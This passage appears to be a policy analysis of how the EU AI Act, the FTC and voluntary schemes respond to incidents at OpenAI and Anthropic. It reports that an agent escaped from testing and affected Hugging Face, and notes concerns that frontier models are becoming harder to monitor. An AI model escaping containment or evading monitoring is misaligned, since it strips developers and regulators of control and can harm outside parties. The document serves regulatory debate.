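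OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the summer's incidents before they told the public, according to officials quoted by Euronext. Both then handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. By 9 October the news agency dpa-AFX had also reported the requests, in *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Commission followed up in November, asking both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

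In October, experts on the Scientific Panel gave the Commission reason to keep asking questions when they told Virkkunen that leading laboratories were building increasingly powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might go unreported. There is no report that the panel has issued a formal warning, which would allow the AI Office to go straight to an evaluation.

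OpenAI and Anthropic have replied to the Commission's requests for information, but their answers are not public. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal proceeding.

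Four months without a proceeding is not slow by EU standards. The Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, and X was not fined until December 2025.

Two American companies told the Commission about serious incidents before they became public, which may be the best evidence so far that the AI Act has influenced developers' conduct. It is unclear whether the companies did so because they thought the Act required it. They were about to publish the incidents anyway and had little to lose by telling a regulator first.

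### Does the Act cover a model before its release?

According to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the two cases raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. A related question is whether it covers *internal deployment*, in which a developer's own staff use an unreleased model for work such as writing code. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reports that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, and cites METR's estimate that in early 2026 developers' best internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones.

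The answer depends on a few provisions. The recital in the table is part of the Act's preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties of its own.

| Provision | Text, in short | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2(1)(a) | Covers placing a model on the EU market, and placing a system on that market or putting it into service in the EU | Duties on a model start only when the developer releases it | Supplying a model for the developer's own business in the EU also counts |
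| Article 2(1)(c) | Covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU | Mentions systems, not models | Includes an internal system abroad if staff in the EU use its output |
| Article 2(6) | Exempts AI made and used solely for scientific research and development | Protects models that developers use only to build better AI | Does not protect a model that also does other work |
| Article 2(8) | Exempts research, testing and development before release or first use | Protects the tests in which the incidents happened | Stops applying if a model escapes and affects the EU market |
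| Recital 97 | Duties start at release, but a model also counts as released once it is part of the developer's own system in service | Exempts purely internal processes that affect nobody else's service or rights | Brings in most models that staff use through internal tools |

On testing, the narrow reading is closer to the Act's text. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as the developer putting it into service. He thinks the Act's drafters never foresaw such a problem.

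The Commission partly accepts this. An unnamed official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. One of the organisations affected, the AI platform Hugging Face, operates worldwide, and the incident also affected customers in the EU.

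The comparison is a good reason for Europeans to care about the incident, but a weaker reason to apply the Act. The Act's scope depends mostly on what a developer supplies and where people use it, not on where an accident does harm, and nobody had supplied the escaped agent to anyone. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which might help the Commission, but the companies had apparently meant to keep their tests isolated.

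The broad reading is stronger for internal deployment. The argument Pistillo considers his most persuasive has three steps. Developers usually make a model useful to their staff by building it into a system, such as a coding agent that can open files and run programs. Under the Act, a company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU. Under Recital 97, once a developer has put such a system into service, the model inside it counts as being on the market. So if Anthropic gave its engineers in Dublin an unreleased model through an internal coding tool, the duties on models would apply. The duties probably would not apply if only staff in San Francisco used the tool and its output.

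A developer could cite the same recital in reply, because it exempts purely internal processes as long as they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A model that only helps build its successor might fit both exceptions. Pistillo calls this an open question. The Commission could make little use of his argument for the summer's incidents either, because he too thinks the Act probably does not cover testing before internal deployment.

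The Commission could avoid both disputes by relying on the duty to manage risk throughout a model's life. If an escaped model later goes on sale in the EU, the Commission can ask whether its developer contained it properly. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the cases told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This looks like the Commission's best argument, but it works only for models that reach the EU market. The companies might also object to fines for events in July, when the duties had applied for almost a year but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

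If the narrow reading prevails, the EU will have little authority over frontier models during the period when their developers know least about them. A developer could reserve its strongest model for its own researchers for months and sell only weaker ones in Europe. The AI Office would then supervise the weaker models but have no authority over the strongest while the developer used it to automate AI research, which the Code of Practice lists as a source of systemic risk.

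California's SB 53, by contrast, expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models. On the narrow reading of the AI Act, SB 53 would therefore be the main binding rule on unreleased models, even though the EU's law is longer and stricter in most other respects.

The Code would still give the Commission some information. In its model report, a signatory must describe how it has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. But the AI Office gets that report around the time of release, too late to influence how the developer used the model before then.

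Europe's slow adoption matters more on the narrow reading, under which the EU has power over a model only if its developer wants European customers for that model. On the broad reading, some of the EU's power would come from a developer's European staff or from effects on European companies, neither of which depends on how many Europeans pay for AI.

The Commission takes a risk by testing the broad reading now. A company could challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, and if the Commission lost, the narrow reading would become settled law. Legislators could then amend the Act, but they have spent the past year trying to simplify it.

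### Arrangements made without the AI Act

On 15 October, seven weeks after the Commission had asked about outside evaluators, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

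The EU may have contributed to this. Both companies had signed the Code, which generally requires outside evaluation, and both had just received questions about it. But the incidents had also embarrassed them in front of customers and American officials, so the timing is weak evidence of a de facto effect.

Resident evaluators could see unreleased models and how staff use them, which the AI Office may have no right to see. The Office has the legal power to demand equally deep access to a model that the Act covers, without letting the company choose the evaluator or edit the report. But METR already has people inside the company. Its agreements with developers could also make it harder for the Commission to appoint METR as an independent expert, so the voluntary schemes may compete with the Office for a small number of specialists.

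Dario Amodei wants to make part of this compulsory. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier laboratories. The government could block risky training, and developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping regulation to suit itself.

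Sacks has a point that a large developer can bear the costs more easily than a new one. But a waiting period would hold back the leading laboratories most, because they have the strongest models. The proposals on assessment and testing resemble the Code, but those on training and internal use go well beyond what the EU can clearly enforce. If Congress adopted them, American officials would have authority over models long before the AI Office did.

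The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has acted without a new law, relying on its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's summaries of American press reports, it confirmed in late September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. On 14 October, the day Virkkunen discussed the EU's requests in a speech in Dublin, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on safety incidents. Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

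The two inquiries make it harder to measure the EU's influence. If OpenAI or Anthropic now changes how it contains models during tests, the cause could be the Commission, the FTC, or the company's own alarm at what happened.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, launched on 9 November, is a European initiative but not an EU law. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already promised the EU more under the Code. The Call could matter more to countries such as Canada,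 which have no comparable right to be told about incidents.

| Arrangement | Who wrote it | Whom it binds | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act's rules on systemic-risk models | EU legislators | Developers that place such models on the EU market | Orders to change, restrict or withdraw the model; fines |
| Resident evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, by agreement with the evaluators | The companies and evaluators that agreed | No public penalty; evaluators can publish criticism, subject to redactions |
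| Amodei's proposals | Anthropic's chief executive | Nobody yet; frontier developers if legislators adopt them | Nothing yet; the government could block risky training |
| FTC inquiries | The FTC, under existing US consumer law | The companies it investigates | The FTC can go to court to enforce its demands, and can act against unfair or deceptive practices |
| Paris Call | The governments and companies behind it | Six countries and ten companies, by promise only | No penalty |

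Only the AI Act and the FTC's inquiries carry legal consequences now, and only the Act has rules written for frontier models. But the voluntary arrangements were quicker, and METR had staff embedded at Anthropic before the AI Office finished reading the company's answers.

The EU also renewed its push for a global AI pact after the Democrats won the midterm elections, according to a November Financial Times article that Uuk summarises. Virkkunen said the Commission was pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, because incidents like the summer's often cross borders and are likely to recur. Von der Leyen thought working with the new Congress offered an opening, but expected it to take time.
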